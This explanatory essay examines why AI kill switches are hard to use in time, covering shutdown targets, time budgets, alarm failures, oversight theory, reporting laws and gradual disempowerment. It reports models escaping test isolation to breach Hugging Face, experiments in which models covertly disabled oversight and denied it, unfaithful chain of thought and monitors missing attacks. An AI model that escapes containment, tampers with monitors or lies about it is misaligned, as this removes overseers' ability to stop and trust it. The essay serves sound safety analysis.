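# Kill switches and the fire-alarm problem: why it is hard to shut down an AI system in time

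## What is an AI kill switch, and what has to happen before it works?

An AI kill switch, or shutdown control, rapidly stops an AI system or cuts off something the system needs in order to act. The idea comes from industry, where refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt the process when conditions turn hazardous. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in November 2026, defines kill switches in general as a means of rapidly shutting down processes "believed to be contributing to an ongoing harmful or unwanted event". An AI version would interrupt the system's operation or restrict the activities contributing to the incident.

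The word "believed" matters in that definition. Even a working switch does nothing until someone forms that belief or an automatic rule takes its place, and this has to happen while the event is still going on. The trigger is the observation or rule that starts a shutdown. Many triggers use a threshold, the value of a measured quantity at which the trigger fires. In a refinery, the quantity may be pressure. For AI, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes measurable levels of capability, such as a model's ability to replicate on its own, at which a developer would have to halt development or tighten security. Someone has to design and run a test to find out whether a model can replicate, whereas a gauge measures pressure continuously.

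In July 2026, models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

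### What there is to switch off

In the Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI says that a factory has one big switch that shuts off all the machines. He calls a kill switch for AI "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". This is partly because "AI system" can refer to several different things, and each has to be stopped in a different way.

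An AI model is stored as a file of *weights*, often many billions of numbers that together determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights do nothing while they are just stored on a disk. Their owner can delete them, but they are as easy to copy as any other large file, and deleting one copy leaves the rest intact. Once a developer has published a model's weights, there are copies on machines the developer doesn't know about.

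*Inference* means running the model. Chips load the weights, take in a question and compute a reply. People who talk about switching off a chatbot usually mean stopping inference, and whoever controls the servers can do that quickly. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but he thought a global cutoff was almost impossible.

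A *training run* is the earlier process that produces the weights. For weeks or months, thousands of chips work through data and practice tasks and adjust the weights a little at a time. Developers save copies along the way, so they can pause a run and resume it later, though this causes delay. Pausing can be a useful safety measure because in some kinds of training the model practises with working software tools, so it can do damage before anyone has released it.

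An *agent* is a model that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, separates the model from the program that acts for it. A model asked to send an email only emits a request, and the email is sent only if the program that holds the account carries out that request. The program is therefore a convenient place to stop an agent. It is conventional software, and revoking its passwords, closing its account or cutting its connection will stop it, whatever the model goes on to produce. This leaves the model's weights intact and need not affect other people who use the same model.

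A *data centre* is the building that houses the chips, with their power supply and cooling. Cutting its electricity stops all training and inference inside, including the work of customers unconnected to the problem. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast this with disconnecting a single chip, and note that broader interventions may cause more collateral disruption. They also note that the developer may not be the one with technical control over a given switch. A firm that rents its chips from a cloud company, for example, does not control the building's power.

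Shutting down one building is not always enough to stop an AI system. The strongest systems run across multiple computers, so there is no single plug to pull (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). Most kill-switch proposals are aimed at frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

### From the first sign to a verified stop

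Even a simple stopping device can fail because nobody uses it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but the second delay was only about a tenth as long.

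Operating the control comes late in a longer chain, and a shutdown depends on all of it:

1. A dangerous change begins.
2. The change leaves a sign that somebody could observe.
3. A person or a monitoring program detects the sign.
4. Someone judges whether the sign means danger.
5. Someone with authority decides to stop the system.
6. An operator works the control.
7. Someone verifies that the activity has ceased.

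An automatic shutdown folds judgement and decision into a rule. Engineers have then done the judging beforehand, when they set the threshold.

The sign of trouble on the escalator was in plain view, but with an AI system it may be in network traffic, a log of commands or the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. OpenAI's new monitoring reads this text, which may not be reliable. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, some of it from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has found that the chain of thought does not always reflect a model's actual goals. Perez cites experiments in which models covertly disabled oversight mechanisms and then denied it. He grants that the test situations were stylised and show only that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. Still, the designer of an AI monitoring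 system has to allow for the possibility that the model will tamper with it, which the designer of a refinery alarm does not have to do for the equipment.

People may also miss a visible warning sign or fail to act on it. OpenAI missed some warning signs before the July breach and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's own technical report. Assigning roles in advance is a partial remedy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to decide who will monitor an agent, who will review incidents and who can stop it before they deploy it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports.

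Next, the person giving the order has to choose a control. Feldgoise and colleagues list what that person needs to know: where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them. The origin can be hard to find. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and according to Perez, OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents.

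Verification is easy to forget because the problem looks solved once the agent stops. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the hypothetical case of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone has to check whether it is pending or has gone through. Accordingly, the NCSC later advised that an organisation should be able to restrict an agent's network access and its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes.

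Perez had two language models from different companies code some 1,400 reports of harm from a public database of AI incidents. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing varied with the type of harm. For informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, there was usually a practical way to intervene, but no one had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and for agents, the missing part was usually the control itself. Coding incident reports with language models is a rough method, and the 80 per cent includes many harms that no one would call emergencies. Still, the figures are evidence against the assumption that once a switch has been built, someone only has to press it.

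### The time budget

A chain that holds may still be too slow. The *time budget* is the period between the first detectable sign of danger and irreversible harm, and everything has to fit inside it:

**detection time + decision time + execution time < time to irreversible harm**

The three times on the left add up because they follow one another. Their total and the time to irreversible harm both count from the moment someone could first have seen the sign. Detection time runs from that moment until a person or a monitor detects the sign. Decision time covers judging that the danger is real and authorising the stop. Execution time runs from the order until the activity has stopped.

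In a hypothetical case, an agent is copying confidential files out of a company and will finish 80 minutes after the first trace appears in the logs. The monitor takes 60 minutes to detect the copying, staff take another 30 to verify that the alarm is real, and shutting the agent down takes 10 more. The shutdown is complete after 100 minutes, 20 minutes after the agent has finished copying the files.

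Halving the detection time would have cut the total to 70 and saved the company's files. Dropping the check would also have cut it to 70, but the company would then be shutting down its agent at every alarm, including the mistaken ones. Even an instant switch would have been too late, because detection and the check already add up to 90. The switch takes the least time of the three steps in this example, so speeding it up helps least. Real cases need not have these proportions, though Vermeer's remark about the cable suggests that execution can be quick when the system runs in a known place.

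Fortune reports that under procedures OpenAI announced in August 2026, automated monitoring should alert internal teams within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run immediately. But that hour begins only when the monitor detects something, and no procedure can control how quickly the harm will happen. Scribner reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If so, an hour would have been enough, though OpenAI made the claim already knowing how the incident had unfolded.

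Other dangers leave much less time to act. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori of agents that drift into forbidden actions through a series of sensible-looking steps. Their monitor caught 94.7 per cent of the violations, with an average warning of 3.7 steps. Assuming, for illustration, that a step takes ten seconds, that is 37 seconds, which is too short for human review. According to Scribner, OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would cut the decision time to almost nothing.

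The time to irreversible harm, on the right-hand side of the inequality, is the hardest part to know. A company can time a shutdown drill and test its monitors on staged attacks, but the time to harm depends on what the system is doing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that switching off the original system may not stop the wider process once other people and systems have acted on its outputs. In that case, the deadline is when the activity spreads beyond the switch's reach, and visible harm may come days later.

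### Three ways to get it wrong

A *false alarm* is a trigger that fires when there is no danger. It starts at detection, when a monitor flags harmless activity as harmful, and reviewers can catch it at the judgement stage that follows. If they miss it, they stop a healthy system. IT Brew notes that critical services may depend on the model. In Hall's article, Vermeer says that competitive and operational costs give companies little reason to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build.

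A *missed alarm* is a danger for which no trigger fires. The change may have left no readable sign, the monitor may have overlooked the sign, or a reviewer may have seen it and dismissed it as harmless. Scribner reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed 20 attacks every time, reliably caught only 8, and caught the other 12 on some runs but not others. Anthropic had specially designed the attacks, so the result does not measure how often the monitor would miss everyday misbehaviour.

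*Late activation* is a shutdown that comes after the harm is done or can no longer be undone. In the invented example, the company's alarm was correct and its staff made the right decision, but 20 minutes too late. Delays can occur at any point after the sign appears, and small ones add up. After the summer's incidents, the NCSC warned that detection after the fact would not be enough and called for real-time oversight and response plans.

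Precautions against one of these errors can cause another. Perez recounts that until 1989 Washington's transit authority did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators, because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

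## What do the fire-alarm comparisons of Schelling and McCubbins say?

Writers on AI risk use the term "fire alarm" for several different ideas. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz used it to describe a way of supervising government agencies in which the overseer waits for outsiders to complain. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about alarms in military affairs, where people often have a warning but fail to act on it. In a later debate, which grew out of a 1968 psychology experiment, the alarm is a signal that makes it socially acceptable to react to a danger. McCubbins, Schwartz and Schelling were not writing about AI, and their ideas apply to it only in part.

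### Police patrols and fire alarms

The US Congress appears to put little effort into monitoring the agencies that carry out its laws. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that this does not prove neglect, because Congress can rely on other people to watch the agencies.

In *police-patrol oversight*, legislators look for problems themselves. For example, they read documents, commission scientific studies, observe agencies in the field and hold hearings (Magazinnik 2020, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, MIT lecture slides). In *fire-alarm oversight*, they set up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor agencies. Congress gives these outsiders access to information and the right to challenge an agency's decisions in court, and makes it easier for them to act together. It responds when they complain.

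McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that legislators want to win re-election. A patrol takes up their time with agency decisions that bother none of their voters. An alarm directs them to a problem that somebody cares about, so they can claim credit for fixing it, and interest groups do most of the work of finding it. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who pointed out in the 1980s that routine oversight takes time and effort and brings little political reward. Fire-alarm oversight, by contrast, makes headlines. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that agencies are highly accountable to Congress.

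Their theory does not explain why Congress also carries out a great deal of routine oversight that no complaint has prompted, if legislators care mainly about alarms. The political scientist Rachel Potter, whose criticism Magazinnik summarises, objects that agencies do not simply submit to the procedures Congress creates, but act first and can write rules in ways that favour their own plans. An AI developer has a similar advantage when it decides which logs to keep and what to publish about a model, since those choices limit what outsiders can complain about.

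### When should an overseer believe an alarm?

Fire-alarm oversight needs outsiders who notice a harm and can report it, and an overseer who has reason to believe them. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) addressed the problem of whether to believe them in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*. An overseer can monitor an agency directly, but this takes time and defeats much of the purpose of delegating the work. It can rely on the agency's own report, though the agency may keep quiet about what it knows. Or it can listen to an informed third party, who may have reasons to mislead.

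In their model, an agency proposes to replace an existing policy, and the overseer accepts or rejects the proposal. Policies are points on a line from 0 to 1, and everyone wants the outcome closest to their own ideal point. The overseer does not know where the proposal lies. An informed outsider knows, but can only tell the overseer that the proposal is "better" or "worse" than the existing policy, and is free to lie.

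As an invented example, suppose the overseer's ideal policy is at 0.5 and the existing policy is at 0.8, which is 0.3 away. The overseer would gain from a proposal at 0.4, which is 0.1 from its ideal, and lose from one at 0.1, which is 0.4 away. An outsider whose ideal is 0.9 prefers the existing policy to both proposals, so it says "worse" in either case. An outsider whose ideal is also 0.5 has no reason to lie, so it would say "better" about the proposal at 0.4 and "worse" about the one at 0.1.

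Lupia and McCubbins define learning as the step from the overseer's beliefs before a report to its beliefs afterwards. Beliefs are probabilities, and they follow Bayes's rule. The probability of a situation X after a report E is:

**P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / P(E)**

If the outsider would make the same report in every situation, P(E | X) equals P(E), and the probability of X does not change. The outsider at 0.9 reports this way, so the overseer learns nothing from the report.

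In the model, four conditions help an overseer learn from an outsider who might lie. The outsider may face a penalty for lying, have had to make a visible sacrifice, or be likely to want the same thing as the overseer, or somebody may be able to verify the report. The penalty need not be large, but its effect is the product of its size, the probability of catching a liar and the probability of then punishing the liar, so it has no effect if any of these is zero. Opposing interest groups can check each other, because a group with a reputation to protect will be careful when a rival is ready to expose it. Lupia and McCubbins conclude that delegating power amounts to giving it up if direct monitoring takes too many resources and none of the four conditions holds.

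Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, points out that those who raise alarms are by definition the people a decision affects. They usually hold more extreme views than the legislature, so the uninformative outsider at 0.9 is not rare.

Bias also affects which problems people report. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe Prendergast's work on the clients of government agencies. Clients complain when an official refuses them a benefit but not when the official grants one, whether or not the decision was right, much as students complain only about grades that are too low. Chatbot users probably have the same bias. A user may well complain when the model refuses a harmless request but will not report it for helping them commit a crime.

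Cameron and Gordon also discuss a study of judges who dissent to alert the US Supreme Court to a colleague's error. A judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the Court starts ignoring the alerts. In their own analysis of elections, Cameron and Gordon add that voters must be able to check an accusation with almost no effort, or the accused politician can dismiss it as fake.

Making an alarm harder to raise discourages frivolous reports, but it can also delay true ones. According to Schneier on Security's *Locked Call Boxes and Banned Geiger Counters*, cities once kept their street-corner fire-alarm boxes locked because of false alarms, and shopkeepers or police officers carried the keys. When the Great Chicago Fire broke out in 1871, a neighbour of the O'Leary family ran into a drugstore to ask for the key. Robert Cromie's history of the fire suggests the locks may have been one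 reason for the slow response. Washington's transit authority took a similar risk when it kept quiet about the stop buttons on its escalators.

### Which AI harms would an outsider notice?

Some AI harms have outside witnesses. A person who loses money to a fraudster with a cloned voice has a reason to complain and may have a recording. Other harms are harder to recognise. For example, a job applicant rejected by a faulty program may never learn that a program made the decision.

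Inside a laboratory there are far fewer witnesses, because developers train and test models on their own computers before release. Their employees may be the only people who see a model misbehave. In July 2026 an outsider, Hugging Face, noticed first because OpenAI's agents had got into its systems. If the agents had done something equally worrying inside OpenAI's own network, Hugging Face would have had nothing to report. Even as the victim, it could not tell where the attack came from. An outsider who only suspects a developer is in an even worse position, because the developer holds the logs and the model. That outsider can rarely offer the kind of checkable evidence that Cameron and Gordon think an alarm needs.

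The hardest cases are harms that leave nobody able to report them. Congress can often wait for complaints because it can overturn a bad regulation or compensate the people it hurt. But an alarm that depends on victims sounds only after somebody has been harmed. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the first reports of illness would come too late to prevent it by stopping the model. In the extreme case that some AI researchers worry about, an AI system kills everyone or leaves people powerless to resist it, and no complaint comes at all. Somebody has to look for dangers of this kind before there are any victims, as a police patrol does.

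### Schelling on warnings that people do not act on

Schelling wrote about failed alarms in his foreword to *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the Japanese attack on the US fleet in December 1941. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces long extracts from the foreword. Schelling argues that the US government was well informed and expecting a Japanese move, not asleep, but that it had concentrated on the moves that seemed obvious and neglected the one Japan made.

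Schelling argues that when a government is surprised, many parts of its bureaucracy have usually failed together. One cause is an alarm that doesn't work, and another is "the alarm that has gone off so often it has been disconnected". A watchman may be inattentive, or he may see the danger and keep quiet because his superior will scold him for getting a senior officer out of bed. Some intelligence is so sensitive that it never reaches the people who need it. Responsibility may be so vague that everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with the problem. He adds that people can't rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late.

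McCubbins and Schwartz expected an overseer to respond once outsiders complained. Schelling listed reasons why an organisation may do nothing even when some of its members know enough to act. All of these could apply at an AI company. Security staff can mute a monitor that produces too many false alarms. The company may have good reasons to tell only a few people about a model's most dangerous abilities, and so keep the information from an engineer who would have recognised the danger. An employee on the night shift may hesitate to wake an executive and halt an expensive training run.

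Schelling also describes how planners come to ignore a danger. A possibility they haven't seriously considered looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it seriously. AI developers are especially exposed to this mistake because a new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, in which case past incidents give little idea of what to look for.

Wohlstetter called the clues that point to an attack *signals* and the irrelevant or contradictory clues around them *noise*. After the event, people forget the noise, and the signals look much clearer than they did at the time. The warnings that OpenAI missed before the July breach can look clearer in the same way, because a reader of the company's report doesn't have to pick them out from everything else that happened in the same weeks.

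Acting on a warning can also make the warning look mistaken. If a government strengthens its defences and the enemy calls off the attack, the predicted attack never happens, and officials may trust the next warning less. Similarly, a developer that stops a model in time may never be able to show that the model was dangerous.

Still, warnings sometimes work. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, American and British intelligence services warned their governments of Russia's attack on Ukraine three months ahead, helped by Russia's public statements about annexing Ukrainian territory. The article adds that most warnings leave room for interpretation, and that officials outside the intelligence services often don't understand the difference between a moderate-confidence and a high-confidence assessment. An executive reading a safety team's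 report could easily have the same difficulty.

People can also act before they are sure. On 11 September 2001 the US authorities shut down commercial air traffic without knowing whether there were more hijacked aircraft than the four they had identified. SKMurphy calls this an intelligent improvisation. By then, however, everyone could see that an attack was under way, and people who want to stop an AI system before it does any harm will not have that advantage. Like a pause in a training run, the shutdown was also easy to reverse.

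### When the response to a false alarm is the disaster

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling considered situations in which responding to an alarm is dangerous. His chapter on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack begins with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but the householder may shoot because he fears that the burglar will. The burglar can foresee this, which gives him a reason to shoot first, and the householder can foresee that too. Either may therefore shoot, even though neither wants to fight.

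The two men are in conflict, but both want to avoid a gunfight. In the preface to a later edition, Schelling (1980) recalls a scholar who had thought conflict and common interest were separable until he read the book.

Two nuclear powers that fear each other's missiles and bombers are in a similar position. Schelling observed that a warning system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, in which case nobody responds, or mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft. The second error could start the war that the system was supposed to deter.

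He returned to the problem in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces. Forces that can react within fifteen minutes may deter an enemy, but they leave a government with an awful choice when it thinks it has a warning but isn't sure. It can launch at once and risk starting a war by mistake, or wait and risk losing its means of retaliation. Forces that can survive an attack reduce the pressure to launch at once, because the government can wait for better information.

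One important weakness of the comparison with AI is that stopping an AI system is normally the cautious response, whereas launching missiles is the reckless one. A company that halts a harmless training run loses time and money, so it can reasonably act on much weaker evidence than a government would need before going to war. The comparison fits better when the response is an attack, for example if a government bombed a rival's data centre because it mistook an accident there for the start of a cyberattack.

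Schelling's point about surviving without a warning applies more widely. A hospital that can work for a day without its AI software can risk shutting it down on a doubtful alarm. If an agent cannot reach a company's backups, the company can take longer to check whether an alarm is real.

### The alarm as permission to react

Schelling's remark about people who wait until they are sure has a counterpart in an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university and asked them to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room. After a while, smoke began entering through a small wall vent. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror and ended the session if nobody reported the smoke within six minutes, by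 which time it obscured the students' view.

Of the 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75 per cent) reported the smoke. Ten other students each sat with two confederates of the experimenters, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of these ten reported it. Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three ordinary students, and someone reported the smoke in only three of them (38 per cent).

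If each student in a group of three had behaved like the students who waited alone, the chance that nobody would report the smoke would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6 per cent, so somebody should have reported it in about 98 per cent of the groups. The actual share was much lower. Students who stayed in their seats said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Latané and Darley's explanation is that each student tried to look calm while working out what was happening, and the others took this calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. With so few groups and students, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

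Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Yudkowsky argued that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but that the alarm matters because everyone hears it and knows that others have too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving the building. He expected no such signal before AGI. There might be warning signs, but people could always argue about what they meant.

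One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that even inventors misjudge how close they are to succeeding. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two flew in 1903. Yudkowsky also described asking a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers. People who cannot say in advance what would surprise them are unlikely to agree afterwards that a particular advance was the warning.

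Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubted that fire alarms work mainly by making it acceptable to react, since an alarm also gives people evidence of a fire and an excuse to leave. She also objected to the idea that a group can't act until one decisive event allows it to. Evidence about AI can build up gradually, and people who feel awkward about reacting can overcome this in other ways, such as discussing the danger openly.

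The main question is whether people will act together on evidence that is still disputed, and the events of 2026 do not settle it. The AI Kill Switch Act quickly followed news of the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that an incident can make a drastic proposal easier to put forward. This fits Grace's view that people can react without an undeniable signal. But the Act is only a proposal, and a breach during a test doesn't establish how close anyone is to AGI. The breach may be what Yudkowsky meant by smoke, evidence that people go on arguing about.

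The smoke experiment is also relevant to smaller decisions. Several reviewers looking at the same worrying log may each wait for a colleague to seem alarmed. If the company has written down a threshold in advance, a reviewer can call for a shutdown by following the rule, without having to appear more frightened than everyone else. Within one company, the threshold would make it socially acceptable to react to a danger, which Yudkowsky thought no event would do for AGI.

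### Reporting duties, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must also give the public a way to report incidents. The proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act would create a national reporting duty.

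Lupia and McCubbins's warning about an agency's own report applies here, because the developer knows most about the incident and may be reluctant to reveal it. Penalties are supposed to overcome this reluctance. Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of its revenue. The state also has to discover the failure to report, which may be difficult if only employees saw the incident.

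The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injured nobody could therefore fall outside the duty.

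The reporting deadlines are also too long for reports to trigger most emergency shutdowns. OpenAI's procedures for pausing a training run allow only minutes. A report that reaches the state one day or two weeks later can help officials see a pattern across companies and prepare for the next incident, but it will rarely help them stop one in progress.

Employees may know about a danger much earlier. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to those who use it. Other staff do not have this protection, although California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report a breach of the law.

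Whistleblowers can be credible for reasons in Lupia and McCubbins's model. They risk their careers by speaking, and they may have documents that others can verify. But that risk also keeps some people silent, and an employee whose colleagues all carry on as normal is in much the same position as the student sitting with two calm confederates.

Embedded evaluators would be more like a police patrol. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. These evaluators could look for trouble before anyone outside the company was harmed, and they would depend less on what the company chose to publish.

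How much they could achieve depends on which logs and unreleased models they may examine, who pays them and whom they may tell. If they need the company's permission to speak to a regulator, the company can stop them from raising the alarm. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

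## Why is it hard to govern a gradual process with an on/off control?

A kill switch is either on or off, so someone has to decide when to use it. If AI models become dangerous gradually, there may be no obvious time to do so. An evaluator who spends a year at an AI laboratory may find each model a little more capable than the last, without ever seeing a particular day on which the models became dangerous.

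Models become more capable from one version to the next, and they do more without a person checking. Misbehaviour ranges from exploiting a loophole in a coding test to breaking into another company's servers. Society depends more on AI as firms and public offices hand work over to it and lose the staff who used to do that work.

An on/off switch needs a threshold somewhere along a gradual process. People who have just crossed it can object that it is arbitrary, because their latest step looks much like the previous one, which others tolerated. While they argue, the losses from stopping grow, and the effects of the process spread to places the switch does not reach.

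### Why a line looks arbitrary from close up

Philosophers call this kind of puzzle a *sorites paradox*, after the Greek word for heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet a million grains clearly make one. Someone who compares each step only with the one before can end up far from the starting point without finding any step worth refusing.

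Suppose a company approves a new model whenever a measure of its risk is no more than 10 per cent above the previous model's. Each release is exactly 10 per cent riskier, so every one passes. After 25 releases the measure is 1.1^25, or almost 11 times its starting value. A fixed limit at five times the starting value would have blocked the seventeenth release, but its engineers could truthfully say that it was only 10 per cent riskier than the sixteenth, which the company was already selling.

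A limit can be arbitrary and still be useful, as speed limits are when they save lives. But people close to a limit have a motive to move it, and sometimes they also have a good reason.

The first version of Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt on its own. In 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more tests and faster preparation but does not automatically raise the safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought models at that level needed the stricter safeguards. That judgment may well be correct, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has changed a threshold because it learned something or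 because the old limit was inconvenient.

### Why stopping becomes more expensive

David Collingridge described a related problem, which he called the dilemma of control, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot predict its social consequences. By the time they know the consequences, the technology is often so much a part of the economy that change is "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted by the blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). A UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, adds that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and that those with an interest in keeping it then obstruct attempts to control it.

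A hospital that starts using an AI system to schedule operations can return to its old method in the first month. After five years, the staff who knew that method may have left, and the hospital may have planned its wards around the new one. The administrator can still order a shutdown, but cancelling operations could harm patients. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet struggle to stop it because there is no workable alternative.

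Collingridge's advice for dealing with the dilemma was to prefer technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out badly. For the hospital, this would mean training staff in the manual method and practising the changeover. The hospital would pay for this every year and might never need it, so a manager looking for savings would be tempted to drop it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider an extreme form of dependence. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over their societies without any sudden jump in AI capability, and without any AI system plotting to take power. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably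 content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens.

If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken. Firms that kept strict human oversight would lose business to firms that delegated more, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues point out that taxing AI profits to pay an income to people who have lost their jobs would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

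When people lose control of AI gradually, it is hard to identify what to switch off. Each system might be doing what its owner asked, and stopping one would leave the rest running. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event. Much of the work of managing it therefore comes later and involves how societies integrate AI and whether people's basic needs are met.

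Governments could at least watch for the change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of the economy that AI produces, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws. But they say researchers still need to work out how much loss of human influence is critical. They also expect companies to try harder to get around a limit when the activity it forbids is more valuable.

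Their argument rests on a chain of plausible mechanisms that nobody has observed in full. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, the drift might stall too. Governments also collect statistics on wages and employment, so they would have some warning. But the economy could be growing quickly at the same time, and voters who are getting richer may see little reason to give up the systems responsible.

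### How far past the line can a stop come?

Even with a clear and accepted line, risk can grow well past it between periodic tests. In an invented example, a measure of risk doubles every 4 months, the developer tests for it every 6 months, and deciding to stop takes another month. The stop itself is instantaneous.

In the worst case, the measure crosses the line just after a test. The next test comes 6 months later, and the stop comes 7 months after the crossing. By then the measure has reached:

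**2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4 times the line**

If the crossing falls halfway between two tests, the total delay is 4 months and the stop comes at exactly twice the line.

Now suppose the test also reads low by a factor of 2. It won't show a crossing until the true value is twice the line, which takes an extra 4 months. In the worst case, the stop then comes after 11 months, at 2^(11/4), or about 6.7 times the line. In general:

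**worst-case overshoot = b × 2^((T + d) / D)**

Here *D* is the doubling time, *T* is the interval between tests, *d* is the decision time, and *b* is the factor by which the test result is too low. Because the delays are in the exponent, each equal increase in delay multiplies the overshoot by the same factor.

Testing more often lowers the worst case, unless haste makes the tests too inaccurate. With an accurate test every 3 months, the worst case falls to 2^(4/4), or twice the line. Anthropic once tested every three months but extended the interval to six in 2024, because the shorter one pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It had also finished one round of evaluations three days late. If hurrying made the three-month test read low by a factor of 2, the worst case would be 4 times the line, compared with 3.4 times for a slower but accurate test.

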